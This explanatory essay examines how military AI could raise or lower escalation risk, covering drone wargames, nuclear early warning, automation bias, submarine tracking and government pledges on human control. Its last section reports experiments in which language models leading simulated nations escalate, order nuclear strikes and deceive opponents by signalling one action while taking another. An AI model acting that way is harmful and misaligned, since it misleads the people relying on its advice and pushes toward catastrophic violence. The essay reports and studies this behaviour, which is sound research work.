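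Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for CNAS, compares the danger to a stock-market crash. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. According to the official explanation, as Scharre describes it, a trading program completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, other firms' high-speed programs reacted to the sale, and prices fell rapidly. Later investigators disputed this account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and a regulator said the trader's conduct was significantly responsible for one of the conditions that led to the crash. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse, whatever started it.

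Trading firms, like armies, hide their programs from each other, so nobody can test how the programs will interact. Rivals can manipulate a program that behaves predictably. People supervise the trading, but a great deal can happen before they react. After 2010, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too fast. They halted trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. No regulator can make both sides in a war stop, so a "flash war", as Defense One (2015) called it, could keep escalating.

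The comparison with share trading works less well for physical weapons. Trading programs respond in milliseconds, but Scharre says in the interview that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, an exchange of missiles several hours, and a ground invasion days or weeks. Leaders would have some time to talk, although they might have only minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are closer to the speed of share trading. Russian cyberattacks have taken down Ukrainian systems in seconds, and Defense One describes how two countries whose defences automatically hack back could create a feedback loop. Scharre expects machines to take over in cyberspace much sooner than elsewhere. He thinks physical combat too fast for humans to keep up with may be 30 or 40 years away, mainly because armies are slow to change. Faster progress in AI might shorten that wait, but it would not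 reduce the time missiles take to arrive.

Shared software, as well as speed, could make a clash hard to stop. Weapons running the same software can all make the same mistake at once, whereas soldiers in the same situation tend to make different mistakes. Scharre illustrates the value of human supervision with the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one case, it mistook a British Tornado for a missile, the electronic check that should have caught the error failed, and the operator approved the shot. In the other, the system detected a missile that did not exist. An operator made the battery ready, apparently without realising that it would then fire automatically, and it hit an American F/A-18.

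Those were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the war. The operators failed to prevent either mistake, but they could halt the batteries afterwards. Scharre warns that a fully autonomous weapon with a similar fault might keep attacking friendly forces until it ran out of ammunition.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes adapting circuit breakers for military AI, but a side that stops alone could leave itself open to attack. Experts in a tabletop wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution still concluded that the United States should adopt collision-avoidance rules for its uncrewed craft even if China refused or cheated, Breaking Defense reported. A drone that gives way in peacetime loses little, but stopping would be much harder once the two sides were shooting at each other.

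### Aguirre's comparison of expected deaths

Autonomous weapons might save many soldiers' lives, and Aguirre asks whether this could outweigh a higher risk of nuclear war. He supposes that if people fight a war, N soldiers die, and the probability that it leads to a nuclear war that kills M people is Pn. If machines fight the same war, no soldiers die, but the probability of nuclear war is Py.

expected deaths with human forces = N + Pn × M

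expected deaths with autonomous forces = Py × M

extra deaths from using machines = (Py − Pn) × M − N

Aguirre's post mistakenly gives the last expression as (Py − Pn)(M − N), which does not follow from the two lines before it and almost removes the benefit of saving soldiers. Under that formula, using machines would increase expected deaths if it raised the nuclear risk at all, as long as a nuclear war killed more people than the conventional one. The correct formula has a break-even point, where Py − Pn equals N ÷ M.

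If machines save the lives of 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill one billion people, the machines cause more expected deaths than they prevent if they raise the chance of nuclear war by more than 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000. Aguirre's conclusion that a very small increase would be enough therefore still holds after the correction.

The argument also holds if automation saves many more lives. One reader replied to Aguirre that armed conflicts involving states kill about 87,000 people a year, and supposed that automation might cut this by a quarter. That would save about 650,000 lives over 30 years and raise the break-even increase in the chance of nuclear war to 0.065 percentage points. Aguirre cites estimates of roughly 0.5 to 20% for the chance of nuclear war between great powers over the next few decades. Even at the bottom of that range, an increase from 0.5% to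 0.565% would cancel the benefit.

The conclusion depends on whether Py is higher than Pn, meaning that machines make nuclear war more likely. Aguirre gives reasons to expect this, but the calculation assumes it and so cannot prove it. If machines instead lowered the chance of nuclear war by 0.005 percentage points, they would save the 50,000 soldiers and, in expectation, another 50,000 people.

The calculation also leaves out the lower political cost of attacking, because it compares two ways of fighting a war that happens in either case. As long as the probabilities are small, one can include that cost by counting clashes:

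total nuclear risk ≈ number of clashes × chance that each one leads to nuclear war

Replacing soldiers with machines could make nuclear war more likely even if it made each clash less dangerous. If it tripled the number of clashes, for example, the total risk would rise unless the risk from each clash fell to a third or less of its previous level.

### How people respond to losing a drone

Lin-Greenberg's experiments are the best evidence that machines might make individual crises safer. He ran seven wargames, randomly assigning 28 people with military experience to teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in an American ally's airspace. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed plane and all four people on board had died. The scenarios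 were otherwise identical.

All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, while none of the four that had lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whichever aircraft they lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group. People on the drone teams joked about the loss, and one said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Two of the teams that had lost a crew decided to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

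Seven games is a small sample, so Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers and asked them to choose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose a milder response when the enemy had shot down a drone than when it had shot down a crewed aircraft. This was true even when the pilot had survived, so the officers were not reacting only to a death.

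In some real crises, countries have shown more restraint when the aircraft shot down had no crew. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

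These results are good evidence about one step in a crisis, the response to a single lost aircraft. Nobody played the opponent, Katunia, so the games stopped before it could react. The participants were Americans with military backgrounds, and elected leaders might care more about public opinion. People also made all the decisions, so the experiments do not test what happens when weapons respond to each other automatically. If shooting down a drone has few consequences, countries may do it more often, as Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame.

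### RAND's wargame

Repeated attacks on machines might eventually lead to attacks on people. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which this happened. The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia, where the United States, its allies and China all had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, published a summary of the moves.

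After some early manoeuvring, China followed its AI's instructions and sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States found this unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, the first deaths in the game. China fired missiles at their fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

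RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintentional escalation, in which a conflict grows worse through misreading or accident rather than informed choice. The effect of speed is hard to see in the published moves, since Japan and the United States chose to sink the submarine after a series of provocations. Two other causes are easier to see: the Americans could not interpret a blockade that an AI had planned, and China may have thought it could attack uncrewed ships and aircraft at little risk. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that each such attack should provoke only a mild response, but in this game the effects of the attacks accumulated.

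RAND considers escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines are in the line of fire, and very likely when those roles are reversed. In the wargame, Japan and the United States mostly used the safer arrangement and China the more dangerous one. But the safer arrangement made Japan and the United States passive, so China controlled when the conflict escalated. A government that noticed this would have a reason to give its own machines more authority.

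Simmons-Edler and colleagues want armies to keep soldiers on the battlefield alongside autonomous weapons, partly so that attacking remains politically difficult. By RAND's reasoning, those soldiers would make a crisis more dangerous once it began, because their deaths would create pressure to retaliate. Requiring soldiers on the battlefield might therefore prevent some wars but make others harder to stop.

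RAND called its study exploratory and ran no matching game in which crewed forces faced the same crisis, so the results cannot show whether machines raise the overall risk. The study did suggest further reasons for concern. Crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones, and machines will probably be worse than people at recognising when an opponent is trying to calm things down.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

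In 2025 Russia often flew drones into NATO countries, which usually tried to shoot them down. But when three crewed Russian jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat, according to MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025). The clashes did not lead to a wider war.

In a book published that year, Lin-Greenberg argues that this is now typical. He says leaders use force in more situations because drones don't put a crew at risk, but the confrontations do not necessarily escalate. He warns that leaders who think of drones as low-risk may get into more confrontations, and he leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous. Clashes involving remotely piloted drones are therefore probably less dangerous than those involving crewed aircraft, but they are more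 common, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Autonomous weapons could also prevent wars by making an attack less likely to succeed. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a wargame about whether long-range autonomous submarines could help the United States deter or defeat a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The submarines seemed promising for surveillance before a conflict and for swarming attacks in narrow waters elsewhere, but they were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait and would not have been decisive. A weapon's usefulness in a simulated battle is only indirect evidence of how China's leaders would react to it.

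Peaceful outcomes in real crises cannot settle the matter either, because the probabilities in Aguirre's comparison are so small. If 100 independent and similar clashes over drones ended without nuclear war, one could be about 95% confident that the chance of nuclear war per clash was below 3%. One would need about 60,000 such clashes to be equally confident that the chance was below one in 20,000.

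## AI in nuclear command, control and early warning

Nuclear command and control systems affect what leaders know during a clash between great powers and how long they have to think, which helps determine whether the clash turns nuclear. Maas and colleagues think AI in and around these systems is considerably more likely than drone swarms to contribute to a global catastrophe. One danger they describe is a machine with the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but in most of the others a person still decides, with worse information or less time.

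### From sensor to launch order

The American system is the best documented. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of rocket engines soon after launch. Ground radars pick up the missiles later in their flight, and officers at a warning centre compare the two sets of data and judge whether the attack is real. If they think it may be, they arrange a call in which military commanders describe the attack and the possible responses to the president, who alone decides. To order a launch, the president reads out a code as proof of identity, and the military sends a short encrypted order to the crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos. The crews check that the order is authentic and carry it out.

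A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15 minutes. Detecting the launch, assessing it and calling the president take up part of that time, so the president might have only a few minutes to decide how to respond. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs about having six minutes to make that decision.

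Other countries' systems differ. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and does not use its nuclear command system for conventional forces, whereas China has weapons on land and at sea that can serve both nuclear and conventional purposes. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so missiles fired by one could reach the other within minutes. The two countries fought for several days in May 2025, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

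Militaries could use AI at every stage:

| Stage | Possible use of AI | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Telling missiles apart from other sources of heat or radar echoes | A false alarm or a missed attack |
| Assessment | Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data into one estimate | One fault distorts the whole estimate |
| Advice | Summarising the situation and proposing responses | Leaders act on a misleading summary |
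| Decision | Authorising a launch | Nobody is there to stop a mistake |
| Transmission | Routing orders around damaged links and spotting intruders | A genuine order fails to arrive, or a forged one does |
| Execution | Steering a weapon after launch | The weapon hits the wrong target |

A rule that only a human may authorise a launch covers one row of this table. The president's decision would still depend on the functions in the three rows above it, including advice. Researchers have found that some language models escalate readily when advising in simulated crises.

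### Six routes to escalation

Maas and colleagues classify escalation with a scheme from the political scientist James Johnson. Escalation is intentional when a state knowingly makes a conflict more severe to gain an advantage, for example by striking first because it believes it can destroy its opponent's nuclear weapons. Johnson divides unintentional escalation into three types:

- Inadvertent escalation results from incorrect information. A leader means to launch, but only because a warning was false.
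- Accidental escalation happens without a deliberate and properly informed decision to launch. Machines fail, people make errors, and a badly run organisation doesn't catch them in time.
- Catalytic escalation is the work of a third party, which provokes a nuclear war between two other states by interfering with the nuclear command system of one of them.

If Soviet leaders had launched in 1983 because of a false satellite warning, that would have been inadvertent escalation. If a faulty computer had sent a launch order that nobody had given, and the crews had obeyed it, the escalation would have been accidental.

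Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could cause escalation and link most of them to particular types of escalation. They do not link the failure of peripheral systems to a type, but it fits best under accidental escalation.

| Route | How AI could contribute | Main types |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Software authorises a launch, or picks targets after a launch order, without human supervision | Accidental, inadvertent |
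| Humans deciding under pressure | Faster fighting leaves leaders less time | Inadvertent, accidental |
| Peripheral systems | A fault spreads to nuclear command from the power grid, an intelligence database or a transport system | Accidental |
| Corrupted information | Fabricated or confusing reports mislead leaders | Inadvertent, catalytic |
| Cyberattack on nuclear command | AI helps an attacker to disable or deceive warning and communication systems | All four |
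| Strategic stability | AI makes one state's nuclear weapons easier to find and destroy | Intentional, inadvertent, accidental |

A state could keep AI out of nuclear command entirely and still face most of these dangers. Its warning centres would still need electricity from a grid that AI might help to run, and its leaders would read news and intelligence reports that an opponent could fake. Maas and colleagues point out that leaders react to what they think the other side can do, so they could rush a decision because they overestimate an opponent's AI or believe in one that doesn't exist.

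Cyberattack can lead to all four types because it is hard to trace. A state might deliberately attack an opponent's command system, either before a nuclear strike or to prevent one. But the victim could mistake ordinary spying for such an attack, or blame the wrong country. In 2023 Maas and colleagues knew of no evidence that states were systematically using AI in offensive cyberweapons, though AI agents have since become much better at finding software flaws.

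The danger varies by country. A misleading warning is more dangerous in a state that keeps its missiles ready to launch within minutes, and new software may behave unpredictably when engineers connect it to decades-old equipment. The danger also depends on diplomacy. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

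The nearest known precedent for automated launch is Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985. It was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American attack killed the Soviet leaders before they could order it. Journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked. The leadership first had to switch it on during a crisis. Sensors then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, radiation and tremors, while the system checked whether it could still communicate with the military high command. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles below.

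Perimeter therefore relied on people to launch, though popular accounts sometimes suggest it was a computer that could start a nuclear war by itself. By Hoffman's account, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but kept people in the final step. Maas and colleagues call the system semi-automatic. It's unclear how much choice the officers would have had in practice, because they would have been underground, cut off from their superiors, with instructions to launch under exactly those conditions. Sensors and fixed rules were enough for Perimeter, which used nothing like modern AI. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system still existed.

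Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made nuclear war less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing the country would still retaliate if the attack was real. Without it, the leader might feel forced to launch before the missiles arrived. The argument is good, but it depends on the system never mistaking something else for an attack. If the system was on, a nuclear accident or a terrorist bomb during a communications failure could have met its technical conditions for retaliation.

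Some commentators in the American defence establishment have called for a similar system that uses AI. Senior American officials rejected the idea and said a human would always be involved in nuclear decisions.

### False alarms

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a satellite system warned a Soviet command centre near Moscow that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tension was already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. He thought the United States would start a nuclear war with far more than five missiles. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. Investigators concluded that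 the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

Petrov could not launch anything himself. His report would have gone to more senior officers, who might also have doubted it, so nobody can be sure that he prevented a war. But his doubts were reasonable, and probability theory shows why it makes sense to doubt an alarm even from a very good warning system.

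Suppose that one alert period in 100,000 contains a real attack, where an alert period is any stretch of time in which the system either sounds an alarm or stays silent. The detector catches 99.9% of real attacks and sounds a false alarm in 0.1% of the periods without one. Then:

chance that an alarm is real = (0.00001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.999 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 1%

In 100,000 alert periods there would be one real attack, which the detector would almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. Because real attacks are so rare, 99% of the detector's alarms would be false even though it is right 99.9% of the time. Making it more sensitive would hardly help, since it already misses almost nothing. Cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to one in 100,000, would raise the chance that an alarm is real to about 50%.

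The numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how likely an attack is. If one alert period in 100 contained a real attack, as might be true in a severe crisis, an alarm from the original detector would be real about 91% of the time. Leaders therefore have good reason to take a warning more seriously during a crisis, but if they overestimate their opponent's willingness to attack, they will trust a false alarm too much.

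A second source of information can help a great deal. In the original example, if another detector of the same quality also sounded an alarm, and its errors were independent of the first's, the chance of a real attack would rise from 1% to about 91%. Petrov could check the satellite warning against radars, which sunlight on clouds would not have affected. But if one in ten of the first detector's false alarms had a cause that also triggered the second, the chance of a real attack after both alarms would be only about 9%.

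Using AI to assess warnings is dangerous largely because the same error can affect how several sources are interpreted. If a single model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, one flaw can make the two seem to agree. An officer who sees only the model's combined estimate may not notice that the agreement is false.

Testing the model would be difficult as well. Engineers can collect years of data on clouds, satellite launches and fires, but nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack. They would have to train and test the model on simulated attacks, so they would not know how reliably it detects a real one. They could better measure how often ordinary causes trigger false alarms, but the false alarms most likely to reach a leader come from causes they had not thought of, like the sunlight in 1983.

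### Why a human in the loop may add little

Governments often answer such worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop", a person who must approve an action. How much this helps depends on whether the person can recognise a mistake and is willing to act on it. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, makes both less likely.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. These students missed about 41% of the events the aid failed to point out, while students without the aid missed about 3% of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though it was contradicted by other instruments that the researchers had told them were fully reliable.

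Students in a simulator have much less at stake than officers in a warning centre. Also, not everyone trusts machines too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 people in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew more were less prone to over-reliance. Training might therefore help people rely on AI appropriately.

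Better technology could make the problem worse, because people check a machine less when it is nearly always right. Suppose a warning system produces 100 false alarms and officers catch 99% of them, so one gets through. An improved system produces only ten over the same period, but the officers have come to trust it and catch only 80%, so two get through. Petrov's satellite system was new and known to be unreliable, which made its warning easier to doubt. An officer whose system had been right for twenty years would find a false alarm much harder to doubt.

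An officer with a few minutes to approve an AI's assessment cannot repeat the analysis and may have no access to the raw data. The officer may also be reluctant to reject a warning, because accepting it follows procedure, while rejecting a true one might lose the country its chance to retaliate. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged a 1983 missile warning to be false, was reprimanded, officially for failing to keep his log during the incident.

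The Patriot operators in Iraq could halt their batteries after a mistake, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. A human check before a nuclear launch therefore has to work the first time. It probably works best if the person has a separate source of information, enough time to use it and no fear of punishment for doubting the machine.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

AI could also make nuclear war more likely without being part of any warning or launch system. Nuclear deterrence relies on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Missile silos are fixed targets, so some states hide part of their arsenal on submarines or trucks. As long as an attacker cannot find these, striking first would be suicidal.

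Finding nuclear-armed submarines and mobile missile launchers is partly a problem of data. A submarine makes faint sounds, and a launcher might appear in a satellite photograph, a radar image or an intercepted radio message. Each clue is weak, and there are far too many for people to examine. AI could search all of them, combine the useful ones and predict where a launcher will go next. Cheap autonomous vessels could add more sensors or follow a submarine for weeks.

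Small improvements in tracking can matter a great deal once tracking is already good. Suppose a state has ten mobile launchers, and an attacker can find and destroy each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is p¹⁰:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Missile defence would make the attacker's task easier. If each launcher has a 90% chance of being destroyed, the chance that no more than one survives is about 74%, so a defence that could reliably shoot down the missiles from one launcher would roughly double the chance of a successful attack. In January 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would greatly expand its air and missile defences through a project called the Golden Dome. After an American first strike, it would have to stop only the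 few surviving missiles, which is much easier than stopping a whole arsenal.

Even a 90% chance of preventing retaliation would be a terrible gamble for the attacker, who could lose several cities if the attack failed to prevent it. A leader who already thought war was unavoidable might still take that gamble. Maas and colleagues classify this as intentional escalation.

The state that fears an attack on its nuclear launchers may be the greater danger. It might send its launchers out of their bases early in a crisis, let local commanders launch without orders from the capital, or prepare to fire as soon as a warning arrives. Each step protects its ability to retaliate but makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Better American tracking of Chinese launchers could therefore make a false alarm in China more dangerous, even if China used no AI.

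If an autonomous vessel follows a submarine only to monitor it, the submarine's owner may mistake this for preparation for an attack. Governments cannot easily reassure each other, because a state that revealed how well it could track submarines would help its opponent hide them.

### The case that AI reduces the risk

The same technology might prevent nuclear war. A model trained on decades of satellite data could learn to recognise reflected sunlight, or at least to warn officers when the positions of the sun, clouds and satellite might cause a false alarm. In 1979, data from a training exercise got into an American warning system and looked like a large Soviet attack. AI software that compared the warning with the raw sensor data could have flagged the mismatch within seconds. American officers found the error by checking the sensors, but only after the military had begun to prepare for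 an attack.

The base-rate calculation also supports this argument. If AI cut false alarms from one in 1,000 alert periods to one in 100,000, leaders would face about one false alarm for each real attack instead of a hundred. They would do better still if AI only advised, checking the existing warning system without replacing it, because officers would keep their independent sources and gain another.

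AI could also give leaders more time. If officers needed ten minutes to assess an attack and AI reduced that to two, the president would have eight more minutes to think, consult advisers or call the other side. But the military could use up those minutes by adopting plans that require a faster response. Maas and colleagues also worry about AI speeding up conflicts in general, and time saved in analysis doesn't help if weapons arrive sooner or fighting moves faster.

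More secure communications would reduce the pressure to launch quickly. AI can look for intruders in a network and route messages around damaged links. A leader who is confident that orders will still get through after an attack can wait to see whether a warning is real. Yarynich made the same argument in defence of Perimeter, but communications that survive an attack offer this benefit without anyone having to delegate the launch decision to a machine or a bunker crew.

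There are also good reasons to doubt that AI will make submarines easy to find. Light and most radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and modern missile submarines are very quiet. AI can extract a faint signal from noise, but only if the sound reached a microphone. A day after being detected, a submarine moving at 5 knots (about 9 kilometres an hour) could be anywhere within an area of roughly 155,000 square kilometres, which is larger than England. The attacker would therefore have to follow every submarine at sea continuously, without anyone noticing.

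Experts disagree about how long missile submarines will be able to stay hidden at sea. Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University concluded in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s, as many kinds of sensor improved together. Such forecasts hold only if methods of hiding do not keep up. If they are right, Britain would be especially exposed, because it normally has only one missile submarine on patrol.

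Mobile launchers are easier to photograph but can move faster. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be up to 30 kilometres from its last known position when a missile arrives after a half-hour flight. The search area would be a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres, although roads and terrain would rule out much of it. According to work that Maas and colleagues cite, developers also lack enough reliable images of real launchers to train a targeting system, and some researchers expect this to remain an obstacle. Better models may need fewer examples, but they would still have to cope with camouflage and decoys. The defender can also use AI to choose unpredictable routes or work out when a satellite will pass overhead.

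No state is known to have handed launch authority to AI or to plan to do so. Maas and colleagues found little serious interest in the idea, and Chinese military AI programmes did not appear to focus on it. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would steer itself to its target, but steering a weapon after a human has ordered its launch is different from deciding to launch it. Leaders have little reason to let a machine make the most important decision in government. This is probably better evidence against such a handover than the absence of public plans, since secret plans might exist.

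These arguments suggest that automated launch is unlikely and that a reliable first strike against submarines is a long way off. They are less reassuring about warning and advice, where armed forces have good reasons to use AI and it could either reduce false alarms or make people worse at spotting them. Perry World House argues that the effects of military AI depend more on how organisations use it than on what a particular model can do. It also expects armed forces to adopt AI slowly, which would leave time to agree on rules.

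### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had resisted any talks on nuclear arms for months before the meeting, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. This was the first such agreement between the two countries. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could still let AI detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response. The agreement is a political statement rather than a treaty, and it does not define human control or provide any way to check it.

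The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. That could cover warning and advice, depending on which actions officials consider critical. A later administration can change this policy without congressional approval.

Congress put a weaker statement into law in the annual defence act for fiscal year 2025. The act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the president's decision on nuclear use requires positive human action. The policy rules out a system that launches by itself, but it barely addresses how the president reaches the decision. A crew turning keys would satisfy the principle even if the president had relied entirely on an AI's false warning. In 2023, members of Congress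 proposed a stricter bill to ban spending on autonomous nuclear launch, but it did not pass in that Congress.

The broadest demand comes mostly from countries without nuclear weapons. In the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025), member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. They urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies for ensuring this and to promise that these systems would not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution does not define human control either, and it is not legally binding.

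The vote on the nuclear resolution was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that no nuclear-weapon state supported it, so China must have abstained. Countries agreed much more readily on military AI in general. In committee a month earlier, they had approved a wider resolution on that subject by 166 votes to 5 and the nuclear one by 115 to 8, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

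A state could vote against the resolution without supporting automated launch. Britain and France already had a policy of human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The General Assembly quoted this policy alongside the Biden–Xi statement. The policy resembles the American one of 2022 and also lets each government decide which actions are critical. The General Assembly mentioned no similar statement by Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

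On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries in the treaty that bans nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control and specifically mentioned AI in early warning systems, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states, which would have to carry out any such commitment, boycotted the conference.

The United States and China have continued to talk under President Trump. After Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the Chinese government said that AI must stay under human control. The US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). Lonergan regards these as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less suspicious of each other, rather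 than arms control, because they don't limit weapons or include verification or enforcement. An incident channel could still help if one side's AI malfunctioned and the other needed to know quickly that no attack was under way.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers conventional forces too, which the 2024 statement did not. But Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons or explain what makes an operation "major", and "involved" could mean much less than "in control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government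 has explained how the agreement will work.

Even an officer who approved an AI's assessment within seconds would be involved in the decision. None of these statements commits governments to the more specific safeguards needed against another false alarm like Petrov's, such as keeping at least one source of warning independent of the AI and giving officers time to consult it.

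## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Most government promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions do not cover what advice those humans may take from a machine. Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are likely advisers because they can summarise intelligence reports and propose responses in plain language. Several researchers have tested such models by having them lead or advise countries in invented crises. In one of these experiments, at least one country used nuclear weapons in almost every game. This is weaker evidence about a real crisis than it seems, because much of the result depends on the game's rules. The experiments still give reasons to worry about the models' advice.

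### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model govern eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated, even when the simulation began without a conflict, and built up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never ordered a nuclear strike, and for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 strikes made up about 0.2% of actions or less. The fifth model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Nuclear strikes, one of them justified with "We have it! Let's use it," made up about 7% of its actions.

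In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts, using a short wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among the players or just state what the team would do.

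In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model. When they asked the model to write privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it launched no nuclear strikes. Making its output less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Ten games per setting with one small model is weak evidence for that, and the games still escalated somewhat. If fewer than 50 extra words can halve escalation, a careless or hawkish user could presumably increase it just as easily.

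Later researchers have used much more capable models, had different models play against each other, and repeated questions to see whether the answers change. The newer models were not reliably more restrained.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

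Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action. The announcement, or signal, did not have to match the action. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 options: eight concessions, up to complete surrender; a return to the positions before the crisis; eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps; and ten nuclear ones, from hinting at nuclear use to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

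The models often deceived by signaling one action and taking another. Claude's actions usually matched its signals at low levels of conflict, but in 60 to 70% of its more serious moves it went further than it had signaled. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time.

By Payne's count, 95% of games included tactical nuclear use (limited strikes on military targets), and 76% reached the level of a strategic threat against cities. The table shows each model's wins, excluding games against itself, and how often it reached each nuclear level.

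| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
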